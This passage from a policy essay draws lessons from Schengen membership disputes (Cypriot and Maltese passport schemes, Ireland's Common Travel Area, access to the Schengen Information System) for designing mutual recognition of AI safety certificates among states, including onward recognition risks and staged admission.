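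These figures show that the government ignored its own rules on a large scale, but not that 3,600 dangerous people became EU citizens. An investor's harmless teenage daughter may have received a passport without a proper legal basis, while a criminal with good paperwork may have received one lawfully.

Malta had a similar scheme, although it has been a full Schengen member since 2007. The Commission opened proceedings against both countries in October 2020. In April 2025, in Case C-181/23, the Court of Justice held that Malta had broken EU law by making citizenship a commercial transaction, granted in return for set payments or investments. One of the Court's advocates general had advised it to reject the Commission's case.

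The ruling came four and a half years after proceedings began, and it did not by itself cancel the passports Malta had already granted. Schengen's inspectors could have done little to speed it up, because the rules they checked did not cover citizenship. A state can therefore pass every inspection of its visas and permits and still offer another way into the same territory.

### Ireland's opt-out and the Common Travel Area

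Ireland stayed out of Schengen mainly to keep its border with Northern Ireland open. It belongs to the Common Travel Area, which dates from the 1920s and also includes the United Kingdom, the Isle of Man and the Channel Islands. British and Irish citizens may live and work in each other's countries. The land border is about 500 kilometres long and has more than 200 road crossings, and neither government carries out routine immigration checks there.

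The Common Travel Area removes border checks between Ireland and the United Kingdom, but the two countries do not generally recognise each other's visas. If Salma wants to see Dublin and Belfast, she needs Ireland's permission for Dublin and the United Kingdom's for Belfast, even though she might not be checked on the road between them. A British-Irish scheme launched in 2014 let some Indian and Chinese visitors use one country's visa to visit the other.

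| | Ireland and the Schengen states | Ireland and the United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Documents Ireland accepts | Citizens' passports and identity cards, but not Schengen visas or ordinary residence permits | Proof of British citizenship, and British visas under special schemes |
| Irish documents the other side accepts | Citizens' passports, but not Irish visas or ordinary residence permits | Proof of Irish citizenship, and Irish visas under special schemes |
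| Shared data | Police alerts in the SIS, but no alerts to refuse entry, and no VIS or Entry/Exit System | Immigration data under agreements between the two governments |
| Remaining checks | Passport checks in both directions | No routine checks at the land border, but Irish officers check people arriving by air |

Ireland connected to the Schengen Information System (SIS) in March 2021, after EU evaluators examined its data protection. Irish police can use the system to check whether another state wants someone arrested or has reported a child missing or a car stolen. They cannot see alerts to refuse entry, because these belong to the Schengen border rules, which Ireland has not adopted.

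Suppose Salma's cousin Karim, whom Austria has banned for working there without permission, applies for an Irish visa. Irish officials will not find the Austrian alert, and they may let him come to Dublin. If he then flies to Vienna, an Austrian border officer will find it and can send him back. The gap therefore exposes Ireland more than Austria. Ireland does not enter refusal alerts either, so Portugal would not learn from the SIS that Ireland had deported somebody.

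Entry to Ireland also depends partly on British decisions. A visitor whom British officers admit at Heathrow can fly to Belfast and take a bus to Dublin. Irish law may require him to have Irish permission, but he will probably get there without it. British officers lost access to the SIS at the end of 2020, so they now make those decisions with less information than Irish police have.

The number of people who take this route is hard to measure. In 2024 the Irish justice minister said that more than 80 per cent of recent asylum applicants had come across the land border. Her department inferred this largely because most people applied at an office in Dublin rather than at an airport or port, but some of them may have flown in and applied later. Applying for asylum is also a legal procedure, and the figure is not evidence that Ireland examines its visitors carelessly.

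If Ireland joined Schengen and left its land border as it is, a person whom only British officers had checked could travel from Belfast to Dublin and on to Vienna. Austria would then be relying on British checks without an agreement with the United Kingdom to do so. The passport check between Dublin and Vienna now prevents this, so staying outside the border-free area protects both Ireland's open land border and the other states.

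### Onward recognition among three states

Onward recognition means accepting a document that the partner state itself accepted from a third state. Suppose Canada recognises AI safety certificates from Singapore, and Singapore recognises those from Marland, an invented country with less experienced testers. Canada has no agreement with Marland. Suppose also that Singapore's testers approve 5 per cent of the unsafe models they test, and Marland's approve 20 per cent.

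If Canada accepts only models that Singapore has tested, an unsafe model has a 5 per cent chance of entering. If Canada must accept every model that may lawfully be sold in Singapore, a developer refused there can apply to Marland. The unsafe model's chance of entering Canada then rises to 24 per cent (1 − 0.95 × 0.80), assuming that the testers make independent mistakes. If Marland later recognises a fourth state whose testers approve 40 per cent of unsafe models, the chance rises to about 54 per cent. Two agreements that Canada did not negotiate would have raised its risk about elevenfold.

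An agreement that covers only "certificates issued by Singapore" would not always prevent this. Singapore might issue a certificate for any model Marland has certified, after reading the file but without running a test. Canada would see a Singaporean certificate and have no reason to question it. Each certificate should therefore name the laboratory that tested the model and the body that decided to issue it.

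The open Irish border also has a counterpart in AI certification. A Singaporean company could build a customer-service chatbot on a model that only Marland had tested, then sell the chatbot in Canada. The model would enter Canada without a certificate, so Canada would have to ask what was inside the product.

EU data-protection law already deals with a similar chain. When deciding whether another country protects personal data well enough to receive it, the EU also considers onward transfers to other countries. Japan accepted additional rules on such transfers in its 2019 arrangement with the EU. A state that wants an AI agreement with Canada could accept a comparable limit.

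### Four rules for a new member

The experience of Cyprus and Ireland suggests that a new member of an AI recognition area should accept the other members' certificates before they accept its own. It should get access to data only if it takes on matching duties, and its recognition of certificates from outside states should not extend to the other members. The members should also close other routes to the same market. Each of these rules has weaknesses, which are easier to see in a hypothetical case where a country called Marland applies to join an area made up of Canada and Singapore.

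Under one-way recognition, Marland would admit models that Canada or Singapore had certified, while its own certificates would be valid only at home. Its people would immediately get access to well-tested models, and recognition would not expose Canadian customers to its testers' mistakes. But Canada would learn nothing about how reliable those testers are, because a country can accept good certificates for years and still issue bad ones.

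Marland should therefore also issue practice certificates that have no effect abroad, and take the same blind tests as the existing issuers. If Marland refused all 59 unsafe models in a test, the other states could be 95 per cent confident that its false-pass rate for models of that kind was below about 5 per cent. They would need 149 refusals in a row to be equally confident that it was below 2 per cent. A laboratory that refused everything would pass such a test, so the sample should also include safe models.

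One-way recognition should have a time limit, because existing members have little reason to end it. They already sell to Marland, and letting Marland sell to them exposes them to a new risk. After perhaps three years, they should have to accept Marland's certificates or tell it what is still missing.

Matching data access with duties seems fair. Marland should not read other issuers' records of refused models while hiding its own. The EU has applied this rule strictly. The United Kingdom, then a member state outside Schengen, wanted its police to be able to search the VIS. The Court of Justice upheld its exclusion in 2010 because the database was part of a common visa policy that the United Kingdom did not take part in.

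That judgment settled who had a legal right to search, regardless of whether British searches would have prevented crimes. Applying such a strict rule to AI would be dangerous. If Heron could help criminals shut down hospitals and Marland never received the warning, criminals in Marland could keep using Heron against hospitals in Toronto. States should send urgent safety warnings to everyone who can act on them, including governments outside the area, but share confidential test records only with states that have matching duties.

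A ban on onward recognition protects Canada from agreements it has not approved, but it slows the system's growth. If twenty states had to approve one another in pairs, they would need 190 separate decisions. Canada could reduce the work by letting Singapore use Marland's test results as evidence, provided Singapore repeated the most important tests and took responsibility for the certificate. If the model then proved unsafe, the mistake would count against Singapore.

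States might model enforcement of such a ban on the Cypriot plan, which makes onward travel depend on where a person arrived, even if that person is lawfully in the south. Canada could likewise treat models sold in Singapore differently depending on who tested them. This is practical for a hosted model because the developer can block Canadian customers.

Marland's developer might also reach the Canadian market by putting its model into accounting software that Canada admits under an ordinary trade agreement, or by buying a Canadian company and selling the model as a new version of that company's certified product. The simplest defence is to require a recognised certificate for any model above an agreed level of ability, whatever product it is in and whoever owns it.

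This would burden some honest companies. A small firm that sells accounting software cannot test a leading model, so the model's supplier should have to provide the certificate. Weaker models should be exempt. States should also agree on these rules at the start. Cyprus ran its investor scheme for about thirteen years, and the Court ruled on Malta's scheme only after both countries had granted thousands of people a citizenship that is hard to take back.

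### The price of keeping a ready state out

Exclusion causes problems for both sides. Nadia and other foreign residents of Cyprus need visas for short trips, and Cypriot citizens queue at passport control in Vienna. Until July 2023, Cypriot officers also could not search the SIS, so a person wanted in Austria might have passed through Larnaca unnoticed. Schengen states fixed that problem early by connecting Cyprus to the database years before they were willing to accept its permits.

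An AI regime that excluded Marland for too long could lose its cooperation. Marland might stop paying for expensive testers whose certificates nobody else accepted, or join a rival group with weaker rules. It would also have less reason to report incidents to countries that did not trust it.

But the harm from admitting a weak issuer can be much greater, and a state that will bear the risk has a good claim to a say. The concerns about Cyprus have some basis. Cyprus Mail's *European Union pushes to complete Cyprus Schengen accession alongside Ireland security goals* (2026) mentions that some governments had raised the Green Line before the Commission made its proposal, and that the Commission responded with specific rules. Governments that saw those rules on Tuesday could reasonably want more than two days to study them.

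Unanimity also lets one government delay a candidate that is ready to join, for reasons unrelated to its readiness. If each of 25 governments had an independent 2 per cent chance of blocking a candidate over an election or an unrelated quarrel, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 40 per cent (1 − 0.98²⁵). A candidate that expects such a block may conclude that further reforms are pointless.

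Staged admission can help break a deadlock. In December 2022 Austria blocked Bulgaria and Romania from joining Schengen, citing irregular migration, while Croatia was admitted. The governments later agreed to end checks on Bulgarian and Romanian air and sea travel in March 2024, and land checks ended in January 2025. States recognising each other's AI safety certificates could begin with hiring software and add powerful language models later. Stages can also become an excuse for delay, so each should have a date and a published condition for moving to the next.

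Schengen has a stronger reason to require unanimity than most AI regimes would have. Once France admits travellers from Cyprus without checks, Germany cannot keep them out unless it checks its border with France. By contrast, Canada can refuse a hosted model from Marland even if Singapore accepts it. For hosted models, a large majority could therefore admit a new issuer, and a state that disagreed could decline that issuer's certificates for a limited time after publishing its safety reasons.

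Downloadable models are closer to the Schengen case, because Canada could not keep the files out once Singapore had let Marland's developer publish them. A new issuer should gain the power to approve such models last, and only with every member's consent.
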